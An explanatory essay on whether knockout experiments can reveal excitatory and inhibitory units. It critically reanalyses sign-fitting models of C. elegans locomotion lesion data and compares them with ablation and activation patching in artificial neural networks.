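# Can knockout experiments reveal which units in a neural network are excitatory and which are inhibitory?

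## Signs, knockouts and what it means to identify them

An excitatory neuron raises the activity of the cells it signals to, and an inhibitory neuron lowers it. To find out which kind a neuron is and what it does, researchers can perform a knockout, or ablation, in which they kill or disable the neuron and watch how the animal's behaviour changes. People who study artificial neural networks do much the same in software, removing one component's contribution and measuring the change in output. Both groups then have to decide whether a rise in output after removing a unit means that the unit was inhibitory.

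In *Synaptic polarity of the interneuron circuit controlling C. elegans locomotion*, Rakowski, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013) used a laser to kill the sensory neuron ASH in 14 nematode worms (*Caenorhabditis elegans*). These worms moved forward for an average of 12.6 seconds, compared with 8.98 seconds for worms given a sham operation, and backward for 0.93 seconds, compared with 2.80. The team concluded that ASH is probably inhibitory. However, calcium imaging, which tracks neural activity through fluorescence, had indicated that ASH excites AVA, one of the neurons it contacts.

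Both findings can be right. Biologists associate the interneurons AVA, AVD and AVE with backward movement, and AVB and PVC with forward movement. If ASH excites the backward group, killing it weakens the drive to back up and lengthens forward runs, even if ASH has no inhibitory synapses onto other neurons. Rakowski and colleagues preferred a different explanation. Their sign for ASH was an average over its connections, and the link to AVA was only the third strongest of four, so stronger inhibitory links could outweigh it. The forward-time measurement is consistent with both explanations, but neither fits neatly with the result of killing AVA itself. That cut forward movement to 0.71 seconds, which is odd for a neuron that only drives backward movement.

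### Three meanings of polarity

Part of the trouble is the word "polarity", which covers three different quantities. A *connection sign* belongs to one link: it is positive if activity in one unit directly raises the activity of one target, and negative if it lowers it. A *unit sign* is a single label for all of a unit's outgoing connections, and it means something only if those connections agree. *Net influence* is the effect of a unit on some chosen output, summed over every path between the two. (A "unit" here is one neuron in a brain, or one component of an artificial network.)

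A circuit of three units is enough to pull these apart. Let P excite Q with strength 2, let Q inhibit R with strength 1, and let P also excite R directly with strength 1. If responses simply add, the net influence of P on R is

1 + 2 × (−1) = −1.

Both of P's connections are excitatory, so its unit sign is positive, but its net influence on R is negative. If P has an activity of 1 and an experimenter sets it to 0, R increases by 1. Anyone who inferred P's sign directly from this knockout would call P inhibitory.

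Net influence also depends on the output the experimenter chooses. Going by the laser results, ASH has a negative influence on forward time and a positive one on backward time, so its sign is defined only for a particular output. Recording directly from neurons still measures net influence. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated worm neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. They call the results "effective connections" because a signal may reach the responding neuron over any path in the network.

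### Why one neuron can excite and inhibit

Most signalling in the worm's wiring diagram runs through chemical synapses. The sending neuron releases a transmitter, which opens ion channels, called receptors, on the receiving cell. Channels that let in positive ions raise the cell's voltage and excite it, while channels that let in chloride usually hold the voltage down and inhibit it. The sign therefore depends on the receptor as well as the transmitter, and different target cells can have different receptors.

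The worm's olfactory neuron AWC releases glutamate onto two interneurons. *Dissecting a circuit for olfactory behaviour in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2007) reports that it excites one of them, AIB, through AMPA-type receptors and inhibits the other, AIY, through glutamate-gated chloride channels. Whether AWC is excitatory or inhibitory therefore depends on which interneuron it is acting on.

The assumption that a neuron has one sign is often called Dale's principle, after the physiologist Henry Dale. John Eccles's version of the principle is only that a neuron releases the same transmitter, or the same set of transmitters, at all its endings. To conclude that each neuron has one sign, we must also assume that each transmitter always has the same effect. In the worm, this second assumption fails. Fenyves, Szilágyi and colleagues (2020), in *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using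 gene expression data*, listed which neurons make glutamate, acetylcholine or GABA, the three main fast transmitters. They found 256 neurons with exactly one of the three and only 12 with two. But 85 neurons expressed genes for both excitatory and inhibitory receptors to the same transmitter. Hardege, Morud and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel and Functionally Diverse Class of Acetylcholine-Gated Ion Channels*, reported that more than 60% of worm neuron classes have both excitatory and inhibitory acetylcholine channels, while 9% have both kinds of GABA channel.

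Guessing signs from transmitters alone labels about 6% of the worm's connections inhibitory. When Fenyves and colleagues matched each transmitter to the receptors on the target cell, about 30% of the acetylcholine synapses changed to inhibitory, and the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory synapses was about four to one. They also tested both rules on 12 connections whose signs other researchers had established by experiment. The receptor-based rule gave the opposite sign for one connection, and the transmitter-only rule for six. The difference is large, although 12 is a small sample and a receptor gene shows only what a synapse could do.

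GABA is usually inhibitory, but according to the review *Caenorhabditis elegans in neuroscience*, the GABA from one class of worm motor neurons excites another class. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit AIY with glutamate, but Randi and colleagues note that the connection is excitatory because AFD also releases peptides. A connection's sign may also change with operating conditions, in which case a report of the sign must state them. *Decoding the intensity of sensory input by two glutamate receptors* proposes that the link from AIB to the neuron RIM inhibits when the sensory input is weak and excites when it is strong.

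### The connectome and its gaps

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, with a count of the contacts between each pair. The worm has 302 neurons, and the reconstruction that Fenyves and colleagues used lists 20,589 chemical synapses grouped into 3,638 connections. Anatomists can see the direction of a chemical synapse in electron micrographs, because its two sides look different, but they cannot see its sign. Strength is also uncertain. Modellers commonly assume it is proportional to the number of contacts, mostly for convenience.

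The map also includes gap junctions, channels that join the insides of two cells. Current flows from the cell at higher voltage to the cell at lower voltage. An active neuron can therefore raise its neighbour's voltage, and a strongly silenced neuron can lower it, so the connection has no fixed sign. A method that gives every neuron a positive or negative sign has to treat gap junctions separately.

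Most signs in the full *C. elegans* map are still predictions. In 2026, *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network* predicted them from transmitter and receptor genes. Where a target had both excitatory and inhibitory receptors, it used the sign of the majority and left ties as unknown.

### Units, weights and logits in an artificial network

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

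*h*ᵢ = *f*( Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *h*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ ).

Here *h*ⱼ is the *activation* of unit *j*, its output on the current input, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from *j* to *i*. If *f* never decreases, a positive weight makes the connection excitatory and a negative weight makes it inhibitory. Training sets the weights, which then normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Ordinary training does nothing to make a neuron's outgoing weights share a sign, so most artificial neurons have no unit sign in the strict sense.

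Language models also have larger units. An attention head moves information from earlier words in a text to later ones. A learned feature is a pattern spread across many neurons, which researchers extract because single neurons are often hard to interpret. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts with no obvious relation. The model's output is a set of *logits*, one score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A higher logit, relative to the others, means a more probable token. Experimenters measure whether logits rise or fall, as they do with forward and backward time in the worm.

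### Ablation, baseline and activation patching

Ablating a unit means removing its contribution. In an artificial network, the experimenter does this by replacing the unit's activation with another value, the *baseline*, and running the rest of the model. The baseline may be zero, the unit's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on a different input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes these operations in one formal language. Fixing a unit to a constant is a "hard intervention", and fixing it to the value it would take on another input is an "interchange intervention".

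The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. In a circuit where responses add, the change in output is

change = net influence × (baseline − original activation).

Suppose a unit has a net influence of −1 on the output, an activation of 3 on the current input, and an average activation of 4. Replacing its activation with zero raises the output by 3. Replacing it with the average lowers the output by 1. Because the sign of the effect depends on the replacement value, a report that "ablation raised the output" is incomplete unless it states that value.

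*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another. An experimenter might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and store the activation of one attention head, then run the model on the same sentence about the Colosseum and overwrite that head's activation with the stored value. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", the head carries information relevant to the answer. This is the same operation as ablation with a baseline from another input. The main difference is the purpose, since researchers usually use patching to test whether a unit can carry a particular piece of information from one run to the other, and ablation to find out what the model loses without the unit.

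In both procedures, the later parts of the model normally recompute from the altered value, so the experimenter measures the *total effect*, through all paths. The experimenter can instead measure the *direct effect* by holding everything else at its original value and letting only the immediate connection respond. For P and R above, the total effect of P is negative and the direct effect is positive.

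Biologists also have a baseline problem, as the worm neuron RIM shows. Killing RIM makes worms reverse more often, which suggests that RIM suppresses reversals. But activating RIM with light also triggers reversals. In *Behavioral control by depolarized and hyperpolarized states of an integrating neuron*, Sordillo and Bargmann (2021) silenced RIM without killing it, by giving it a chloride channel that opens in the presence of histamine. Reversals became rarer, the opposite of what happens when the cell is killed. Timing did not explain the difference, because 48 hours of histamine had a similar effect to brief exposure. They propose that a silenced RIM still passes its low voltage through gap junctions to the neurons that drive reversals, whereas a dead RIM passes on nothing. They did not measure the current through those junctions, so the mechanism remains an inference. The behavioural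 result is solid enough to show that killing a neuron and silencing it can have opposite effects, even though both could be described as "removing" it.

### Identifiable, constrained and best fitting

A sign is *identifiable* if the data, under stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. Data can also *constrain* a set of signs by ruling out some combinations and leaving several.

In the network of P, Q and R, a knockout can identify one connection's sign while only constraining the others. Suppose an experimenter knows the three connection strengths but none of the signs, which leaves eight possible sign assignments. Knocking out P when its activity is 1 raises R by exactly 1, so P's net influence on R is −1. Since the direct link has strength 1 and the path through Q has strength 2, the direct link must be excitatory and the path through Q inhibitory overall. The two signs along that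 path must therefore differ, but the knockout doesn't show whether P excites Q and Q inhibits R, or P inhibits Q and Q excites R. If the experimenter knows only that R went up, and not by how much, four assignments remain possible and the direct link could have either sign.

The data may not identify the signs in the best-fitting assignment. Measurements are noisy and models are approximate, so usually no assignment matches exactly and the researcher ranks them by error. One will normally rank first even if the next fits almost as well. When Rakowski and colleagues scored every sign assignment for seven worm neurons against their lesion data, the best had an error of 0.3625 and made all seven inhibitory. The next had an error of 0.3651 and made AVB excitatory. I would not call AVB's sign identified on the basis of a gap of under one per cent.

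The lesion fit relied on the assumption that each neuron has one sign. If a neuron has both excitatory and inhibitory connections, even a unique best fit can be wrong about some of them. Rakowski and Karbowski (2017), in *Optimal synaptic signaling connectome for locomotory behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans*, later dropped that assumption and looked for a sign for each connection, which allows far more possible answers.

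The worm and the artificial network start from very different positions:

| | Worm | Artificial network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which units connect | Known from the connectome | Known exactly |
| Strength of a connection | Contact counts stand in for it | The size of the weight |
| Sign of a connection | Measured for a few, predicted for most | The sign of the weight |
| Signals outside the wiring | Present, and missing from the map | None |
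| Activity | Partial recordings | Every activation on every input |
| Repeating a knockout | Different animals, variable behaviour | Same model, same input |

For the worm, then, knockouts are a way to find signs that the map leaves out. In an artificial network, researchers can read the weights directly, and Geiger and colleagues remark that in an obvious sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a model. They still ablate components because they lack an account of what each one contributes to behaviour once its effects have passed through everything downstream. Such accounts have an identifiability problem too. Barez and colleagues warn that the circuits researchers extract from models can be hard to validate because more than one circuit may reproduce the same behaviour.

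## Fitting every sign assignment to the movement of lesioned worms

To infer signs from lesions, researchers need a model that predicts behaviour from a wiring diagram. They give each neuron in the model a sign, delete the neurons they killed in real worms, and compare the model's predictions with what the worms did. Then they repeat the comparison with different signs. In a small circuit they can try every sign assignment, and they take the one with the closest predictions as their estimate.

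This method builds on lesion studies of how worms respond to touch. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, used electron micrographs to trace the connections among six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons. They also killed the precursors of particular cells with a laser and watched how the worms behaved. Wicks's doctoral thesis, *A circuit analysis of habituation in Caenorhabditis elegans*, used lesions to find the neurons behind tap withdrawal, a related reflex in which a worm usually backs up when someone taps its dish. Wicks, Roehrig and Rankin (1996), in *A dynamic network simulation of the nematode tap withdrawal circuit*, simulated that circuit and used behaviour to predict what its synapses do. Rakowski and colleagues applied the same idea to ordinary crawling, using their own lesions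 and searching through every combination of signs.

### The lesions

The crawling study covers seven types of neuron: the interneurons AVA, AVD, AVE, AVB and PVC, the sensory neuron ASH, and DVA, which has a sensory role but also contacts the motor neurons directly. The team killed neurons in first-stage larvae, singly and in groups of up to four, and tested the worms as adults. They made 17 kinds of lesion, with 4 to 22 worms in each group, and gave sham operations to 43 controls. Each worm spent five minutes settling on a plate without food. The team then filmed it for five minutes and analysed the middle four. Their software measured the average length of forward and backward runs and counted any speed below 0.05 mm per second as a pause.

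The table lists the controls and ten of the lesions. The forward fraction is the forward time divided by the sum of the forward and backward times.

| Neurons killed | Worms | Forward (s) | Backward (s) | Forward fraction | Reversals per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (sham operation) | 43 | 8.98 | 2.80 | 0.76 | 5.3 |
| ASH | 14 | 12.6 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.8 |
| PVC | 12 | 12.0 | 1.89 | 0.86 | 5.5 |
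| AVA | 11 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 10.3 |
| AVD | 4 | 4.23 | 3.12 | 0.58 | 3.5 |
| AVB | 8 | 2.26 | 2.14 | 0.51 | 6.1 |
| DVA | 22 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 0.55 | 10.0 |
| AVA, PVC | 11 | 4.09 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| AVB, PVC | 5 | 0.91 | 1.19 | 0.43 | 15.0 |
| AVA, AVB, PVC | 8 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 6.1 |
| AVA, AVB, AVE, PVC | 10 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 8.7 |

These results are hard to interpret one neuron at a time. PVC is one of the forward neurons, yet worms without it made longer forward runs than the controls. Among worms that lacked AVB, those that also lacked PVC made shorter forward runs (0.91 seconds against 2.26). Among worms that lacked AVA, those that also lacked PVC made much longer forward runs (4.09 seconds against 0.71). PVC's effect on forward time therefore depends on which other neurons are present. Rakowski and colleagues argued that only a calculation over the whole network could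 explain the results of the multiple lesions.

### From signs to voltages

The model describes each neuron by a single number, *V*, its average voltage above rest in millivolts. The interneurons and DVA have graded voltages in the model, without all-or-nothing spikes. Once the circuit has settled, neuron *i* satisfies

*V*ᵢ = Σⱼ εⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *H*(*V*ⱼ) + Σⱼ *g*ᵢⱼ (*V*ⱼ − *V*ᵢ) + *X*ᵢ.

The first sum is the input through chemical synapses. The sign εⱼ is +1 if the sending neuron *j* is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. It depends only on the sender, so all of a neuron's chemical synapses share one sign. The strength *w*ᵢⱼ equals 400 × *q*ₛ × the number of synaptic contacts from *j* to *i*, where *q*ₛ is the conductance of one synapse in nanosiemens. *H* is an S-shaped curve that converts the sender's voltage into a fraction of its maximum output:

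*H*(*V*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−0.15 (*V* − 45)]).

The second sum is the current through gap junctions. Its strength *g*ᵢⱼ equals 10 × *q*ₑ × the number of gap junctions, where *q*ₑ is the conductance of one junction. The last term, *X*ᵢ, represents input from the rest of the nervous system. It is 2 mV for neurons that receive weak input and 2 + σ mV for those that receive strong input. Nobody had measured which neurons receive strong input, so the team treated this as another unknown.

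Flipping a neuron's sign in this model reverses the effect of its synapses without changing their strength, because of the voltages the team assumed. The resting voltage is −40 mV, excitatory synapses pull a cell towards 0 mV, and inhibitory synapses pull it towards −80 mV, so both targets are 40 mV from rest. The inhibitory figure is the midpoint of a range from −70 to −90 mV. At −70 mV, an inhibitory synapse would be only three quarters as strong as an excitatory one.

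ASH has no equation of its own, because it receives input from many neurons outside the model. The team set its voltage by hand at four levels and got the best fit with 27 mV. At that voltage, ASH's three contacts onto AVD shift AVD by about 7.6 mV when *q*ₛ is at its best-fitting value of 0.1. By comparison, AVD has nearly 16 contacts onto AVA, the most between any two of the interneurons, but at 2 mV above rest it supplies AVA with only about 1 mV of input. Rakowski and colleagues found that ASH's sign had a particularly strong effect on the fit, which must be partly because they gave ASH such a high voltage.

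Two more equations of the same form give *E*_f and *E*_b, the voltages of the motor neurons for forward and backward movement. To simulate a lesion, the team set the dead neuron's ε to zero and removed its gap junctions. The surviving neurons kept the same outside input.

### From voltages to a forward fraction

The model still needs a rule that turns motor-neuron voltages into behaviour. In an earlier draft of the paper, Rakowski and colleagues derived one by treating the worm as a system with three states: forward, backward and stopped. They assumed that the probabilities of the two moving states are

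*P*_f = *Z* exp[(*E*_f − *E*_b − Δ)/η₀] and *P*_b = *Z* exp[(*E*_b − *E*_f − Δ)/η₀],

where Δ is a threshold for starting to move, η₀ is a noise level and *Z* makes the three probabilities add up to one. Dividing the first expression by the second removes both *Z* and Δ. If the ratio of probabilities equals the ratio of times, then

*T*_f / (*T*_f + *T*_b) = 1 / (1 + exp[(*E*_b − *E*_f)/η]), with η = η₀/2.

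This is the logistic function. The best fit has η = 1.05 mV, so *E*_f must exceed *E*_b by 1.2 mV to produce the controls' forward fraction of 0.76, and by 2.7 mV to produce the ASH lesion's 0.93.

The team did not need to model pauses, because the probability of stopping also cancels in this formula. But the fit leaves out much of what they measured. Forward runs lasted 0.71 seconds in worms without AVA and 4.23 seconds in worms without AVD. Worms without AVA also reversed three times as often and paused for twice as long. Yet the forward fractions for the two lesions are 0.573 and 0.576, so the two results are almost identical in the fit. Killing AVA cut forward time by more than 90%, the largest single-neuron effect in the experiment, though the fit uses only the drop in forward fraction from 0.76 to 0.57.

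Calling the ratio a fraction of time is also a problem, because *T*_f and *T*_b are average lengths of single runs. The ratio gives the share of moving time spent going forward only if forward and backward runs are equally common. After an AVA lesion, runs and pauses each lasted about 0.6 seconds, which implies roughly 50 runs a minute, but the worms reversed only 10.3 times a minute. Most runs must therefore have resumed the direction of the previous one, so forward and backward runs may not have been equally common.

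The formula also assumes that *E*_f and *E*_b have equal and opposite effects on movement and that no other neural variable matters. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* proposes instead that reversing may act as a brake on forward movement. If this hypothesis is right, the difference between the two voltages may not reliably predict how long worms spend moving in each direction. Rakowski and colleagues reported that their predicted signs did not depend on the precise shape of the curve linking activity to movement. This addresses the concern about using a logistic function, but changing the curve would not recover the run lengths and pauses that the ratio leaves out.

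### Scoring 8,192 circuits

Seven neurons with two possible signs each give 2⁷ = 128 sign assignments. Six of the neurons (all but ASH) can receive weak or strong outside input, which gives 2⁶ = 64 input patterns. Together that makes 8,192 circuits. For each one, the team computed the forward fraction in the intact circuit and after each of the 17 lesions, and measured the distance from the real results:

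*D* = √[ Σₐ (*R*ₐ,model − *R*ₐ,worm)² ].

*R*ₐ is the forward fraction in condition *a*, and the sum runs over all 18 conditions. They repeated this for several values of the strong input σ and of ASH's voltage, tuning the two conductances and the noise level each time.

Guessing 0.64 for every condition gives a distance of about 0.56 from the data. Even a perfect model would have a distance of about 0.28, given the standard errors that Rakowski and colleagues published and assuming that errors in forward and backward times are independent. Their best circuit had a distance of 0.3625. Its correlation with the measured fractions is 0.74, so it clearly captures something about the lesions. However, the fit used all 18 conditions, so the circuit's distance does not show how well it would predict a new lesion.

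These are the eight best sign assignments at the best-fitting input strength, σ = 8 mV:

| Rank | Excitatory neurons (the rest are inhibitory) | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 0.3625 |
| 2 | AVB | 0.3651 |
| 3 | AVD, DVA | 0.374 |
| 4 | AVB, AVD, DVA | 0.377 |
| 5 | AVB, DVA | 0.380 |
| 6 | DVA | 0.383 |
| 7 | AVA, DVA | 0.396 |
| 8 | AVA | 0.409 |

Dividing a distance by √18 gives the root-mean-square error per condition, which is 0.0854 for the all-inhibitory circuit and 0.0861 for the same circuit with AVB excitatory. The difference of 0.0007 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. For example, the forward fraction after the AVD lesion, 0.58, comes from four worms and has a standard error of about 0.11.

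A noisy measurement can change the ranking of two circuits only if they predict different values for it. The squared distances of the top two circuits differ by 0.0019. Moving the AVD measurement by one standard error would change that difference by 2 × 0.11 × *d*, where *d* is the gap between the two circuits' predictions for the AVD lesion. A gap of 0.009 would be enough to make the circuits tie if the measurement moved in the right direction. This calculation includes error in only one of the 18 conditions.

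Another way to compare the circuits is to ask how much more probable the data are under one than under the other. If errors are independent, follow a bell curve and have a typical size *s*, that ratio is

exp[(*D*₂² − *D*₁²) / (2*s*²)].

With *s* = 0.085, the all-inhibitory circuit is favored over the second-place circuit by only about 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence about AVB. The ratio is about 12 to 1 against the eighth-place circuit, where AVA is excitatory. That is better evidence about AVA, though it still depends on the rest of the model being right.

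The distance formula also gives all 18 conditions equal weight. The standard error of the forward fraction is about 0.014 after the ASH lesion and about 0.12 after the lesion of AVA, AVB, AVE and PVC. A miss of 0.1 is therefore about seven standard errors in the first case and less than one in the second, but it adds the same amount to the score. Dividing each miss by its standard error would be more usual, and the scores are so close that this could well change their order.

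The tuning is another reason for doubt. At each input strength, the tables in Rakowski and colleagues list one set of conductances, one noise level and one input pattern for all eight circuits. Tuning each circuit separately might bring the AVB-excitatory circuit even closer to the best-fitting one.

### Why AVB's sign hardly matters

Rakowski and colleagues explained the near-tie by noting that AVB drives the forward motor neurons mainly through gap junctions, and that its chemical synapses onto them are too weak to matter. The contact counts support this explanation. After averaging the left and right sides, the model has 13.75 gap junctions between AVB and the forward motor neurons, but only 0.25 of a chemical contact. If AVB sat at 10 mV and the forward motor neurons had no other input, the gap junctions would bring them to about 9.3 mV with the best-fitting conductances. Making AVB's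 chemical synapses excitatory or inhibitory would change that by less than 0.01 mV.

AVB has other targets, including almost seven chemical contacts onto AVA, so its sign has some effect on the predictions. But its main route to behaviour works equally well with either sign. Killing AVB removes its gap junctions as well as its chemical synapses, and most of the resulting change in movement may come from losing the gap junctions. Near-ties also have more general causes, which a later section covers.

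The same mechanism explains how a circuit of inhibitory neurons can move a worm. In the best-fitting circuit, AVB and PVC receive strong outside input, and AVB excites the forward motor neurons through gap junctions. When the worm backs up, AVA excites the backward motor neurons in the same way, even though it is classed as inhibitory because its chemical synapses inhibit the other interneurons.

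The worst circuits were mostly excitatory, whichever neurons received strong input. Their distances were about 2.0, far worse than guessing the same fraction every time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to excitatory circuits, because for this overview the team used conductances and noise tuned for the best circuit, and they might do better with weaker synapses. Still, no circuit in the full search beat the all-inhibitory one. Within the model, the lesion results support inhibition overall much more strongly than they support a particular sign for AVB.

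### A stronger input reverses PVC

The ranking depends on σ, the size of the strong outside input, which nobody had measured in these neurons. Rakowski and colleagues reported the eight best sign assignments at four values of σ. The table shows how many of the eight make each neuron inhibitory.

| Neuron | σ = 4 mV | σ = 6 mV | σ = 8 mV | σ = 12 mV | Average share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
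| ASH | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| AVE | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0.94 |
| AVA | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0.88 |
| PVC | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0.72 |
| DVA | 6 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 0.66 |
| AVB | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| AVD | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.50 |
| *Best distance* | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.3625 | 0.383 | |

At 8 mV, PVC is inhibitory in all eight, but at 12 mV it is excitatory in the top six and inhibitory only in the last two. DVA changes from mostly excitatory at 8 mV to always inhibitory at 12 mV. Besides the stronger input, the retuned fit at 12 mV has gap junctions three times as strong (0.3 nS instead of 0.1). PVC's sign therefore depends on a combination of assumed and fitted quantities that the lesion experiment did not measure separately.

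The fit is better at 8 mV than at 12 mV, which is a reason to give the 8 mV answer more weight, but the difference is small. The best circuit at 12 mV has AVB, AVD and PVC excitatory and a distance of 0.383, which would tie for sixth place in the 8 mV ranking. By the same calculation as before, the data favour the all-inhibitory circuit at 8 mV over this one by a little less than 3 to 1, which few people would consider enough to settle PVC's sign.

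ASH is the only neuron that is inhibitory in all 32 listed circuits, yet its link to AVA looked excitatory in calcium imaging. The published paper attributes the mismatch to averaging over ASH's connections, but the earlier draft points to a limitation of the model. The model allows only excitatory outside input to the interneurons, and Rakowski and colleagues wrote that leaving out an inhibitory component could sometimes lead to wrong predictions about ASH's synapses. If so, ASH is inhibitory in every circuit because every version of the model has this restriction. Later recordings offer a more direct check.

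### The share of the top eight is not a probability

Rakowski and colleagues called the shares in the last column of that table probabilities, writing, for example, that AVE is inhibitory with probability 0.938 and AVB with probability 0.5. They also interpreted each share as the fraction of a neuron's connections that are inhibitory, which would make about half of AVB's synapses excitatory and half inhibitory.

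Either reading is hard to justify. A probability should give more weight to circuits that fit better, and it should not depend on where the list stops. These shares count the eight listed circuits equally and ignore the other 120 sign assignments. Averaging over four input strengths then gives equal weight to σ = 4 mV, where the best distance is 0.414, and σ = 8 mV, where the eighth-best distance is 0.409. Every circuit on the 8 mV list therefore fits better than any circuit on the 4 mV list.

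The second reading has a more basic problem. In every circuit the team tested, all of AVB's chemical synapses had the same sign, so the search can't show that an AVB with half its synapses excitatory fits best. At 12 mV, the eight circuits form four pairs, and the two circuits in each pair differ only in AVB's sign, so AVB is excitatory in exactly half of them. When flipping a neuron's sign barely changes the score, both versions tend to make the list, which puts the share near one half. AVB's share of one half therefore means that the data barely constrain its sign in this model.

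A high share can be misleading too, as AVE's 0.938 shows. The team killed AVE only in worms that also lost AVA, AVB and PVC. Those worms had a forward fraction of 0.61 (standard error about 0.12), compared with 0.66 (about 0.10) for worms that lost those three neurons but kept AVE. Removing AVE therefore had no detectable effect on the forward fraction, which is the quantity the model fits. The fit can still favour one sign for AVE because that sign affects the model's predictions for the other lesions, in which AVE is alive. The 0.938 comes from the model's account of those lesions, and any mistake in that account carries over to AVE's share.

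Because eight is an arbitrary number, the team repeated the count with the 20 best sign assignments at σ = 8 mV and found what they described as a qualitatively similar picture. ASH, AVA, AVE and PVC were inhibitory in most of them, and AVB and AVD were the most likely to be excitatory. This is a reasonable check, and it makes the result for the first four neurons more credible at that input strength. It doesn't address the reversal of PVC, which happens at a different input strength. It is also less reassuring for the other three neurons, because extending the list changed which of them looked most likely to be excitatory. In the top eight at 8 mV, DVA was excitatory most often, in five circuits, while AVD was excitatory in only two.

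The search would be more useful if it listed every circuit that fits about as well as the best one, given the measurement error, and reported only the signs they all share. With the published tables, this would leave the signs of AVB, AVD, DVA and PVC undetermined at fairly modest tolerances. The sign of ASH would still be reported, and perhaps those of AVA and AVE, subject to the assumptions about outside input and one sign per neuron.

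### The earlier signs from tap withdrawal

Rakowski and colleagues compared their signs with those of Wicks and colleagues, who had predicted that most interneurons in the tap-withdrawal circuit are inhibitory. The two studies agree on that general point but disagree about PVC and AVD. The tap study found that both are probably excitatory, while in the crawling study PVC is probably inhibitory and AVD could be either.

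The models disagree on the signs despite having much in common. Rakowski and colleagues took the steepness of the curve *H* and the cells' leak conductance from the tap study, and their resting voltage is consistent with the value suggested there. They proposed that the signs might differ because the tap study relied on an older, incomplete wiring diagram, left out AVE, and included a slightly different set of neurons. The studies also looked at different behaviours, the response to a tap and spontaneous crawling.

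The two studies may not conflict, even though they rank different sign assignments first. In the crawling study's ranking at σ = 12 mV, the second-place circuit has PVC and AVD excitatory, as in the earlier tap study, and the other five neurons inhibitory. Its distance is 0.386. It fits the crawling data almost as well as the best circuit overall, with a typical miss of 0.091 per condition against 0.085, so the crawling lesions give little reason to reject the tap study's assignment.

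The tap model also had limits. Roehrig, in *Computational model of a behaviour in c. elegans and a resulting framework*, a thesis that grew out of the tap work, reported that a model with all the available anatomical and physiological data could not explain why the worm's response continues after the stimulus has ended. Worms may also respond to a tap by reversing, speeding up or doing nothing. Islam, DeFrancisco and colleagues (2015), in *Model Checking Tap Withdrawal in C. Elegans*, pointed out that a model with fixed parameters typically produces only the most common response. They analysed the 1996 model mathematically and found ranges of parameter values that produce each of the three. The same wiring can therefore give different behaviour when other quantities change, which makes it harder to infer signs from behaviour.

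Other modellers have nevertheless used signs from this line of work. *SIM-CE* (2017), a simulation platform for the worm's nervous system, includes a tap-withdrawal circuit of eight neurons and almost 360 synapses, with signs from a 1997 evaluation by Wicks and Rankin. When users stimulate the front of the simulated worm, AVA becomes active, AVB falls silent and the worm backs up, as expected. If the 1997 signs were chosen to reproduce tap behaviour, as the 1996 predictions were, this success is weak evidence that the signs are correct.

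## Checking the inferred worm signs against recordings

The 2013 search gave each neuron a single sign. Four years later, Rakowski and Karbowski fitted the same lesion results with a separate sign for each connection. In their best fit, every connection strong enough to test was inhibitory, including those onto the motor neurons. Other researchers' direct recordings from several of these neurons support the fit on one important connection and contradict it on another.

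### A sign for each connection

The seven-neuron circuit has 38 chemical connections, so there are 2³⁸, or about 270 billion, ways to assign their signs. Rakowski and Karbowski removed the 12 weakest connections, which averaged 0.75 contacts or fewer, and this left 2²⁶, or about 67 million, assignments. They also let the outside input to each of six neurons be excitatory or inhibitory, which the 2013 model did not allow. In addition, they tuned six continuous quantities, such as the conductance of a synapse.

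Trying every combination would have taken too long, so the search used a genetic algorithm, which starts with a pool of candidate circuits, makes new ones by altering and mixing them, and keeps a new circuit if it fits better than the old one. A run took about an hour on 1,024 parallel threads. But this method can settle on a fairly good circuit and miss the best one.

They also changed the score so that noisy measurements count for less. For each of the same 18 conditions, it divides the miss by *s*ₐ, the standard deviation of the measurement:

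SED = √[ Σₐ ((*R*ₐ,model − *R*ₐ,worm) / *s*ₐ)² ].

As before, *R*ₐ is the forward fraction. If every prediction missed by one standard deviation, the score would be √18, or 4.24. The best circuit scored 5.36, so its predictions typically missed by about 1.26 standard deviations.

That is a reasonably close fit, but the search adjusted 26 connection signs, six input signs and six continuous quantities to match only 18 measurements. With more unknowns than measurements, a close fit is weak evidence for any particular sign. The case for the all-inhibitory circuit therefore depends on how much worse the alternatives fit.

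Rakowski and Karbowski repeated the search 30 times with slightly different contact counts. In 28 of the runs, every connection came out inhibitory, with scores from 5.30 to 13.86. The other two runs, which scored 10.42 and 54.81, produced a mixture of signs, and the pair dismissed them as searches that had got stuck. The signs of the outside inputs were less stable. The two best runs, which scored 5.30 and 5.43, gave opposite signs for AVE's input.

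Rakowski and Karbowski also took the best circuit and flipped the sign of one connection at a time. Some flips hardly changed the score, including those of the connections from AVA to AVD and from PVC to AVE, so the lesion data don't determine these signs. But making AVA's connection to the backward motor neurons excitatory raised the score about tenfold, which means a much worse fit. They concluded that this connection "cannot be excitatory".

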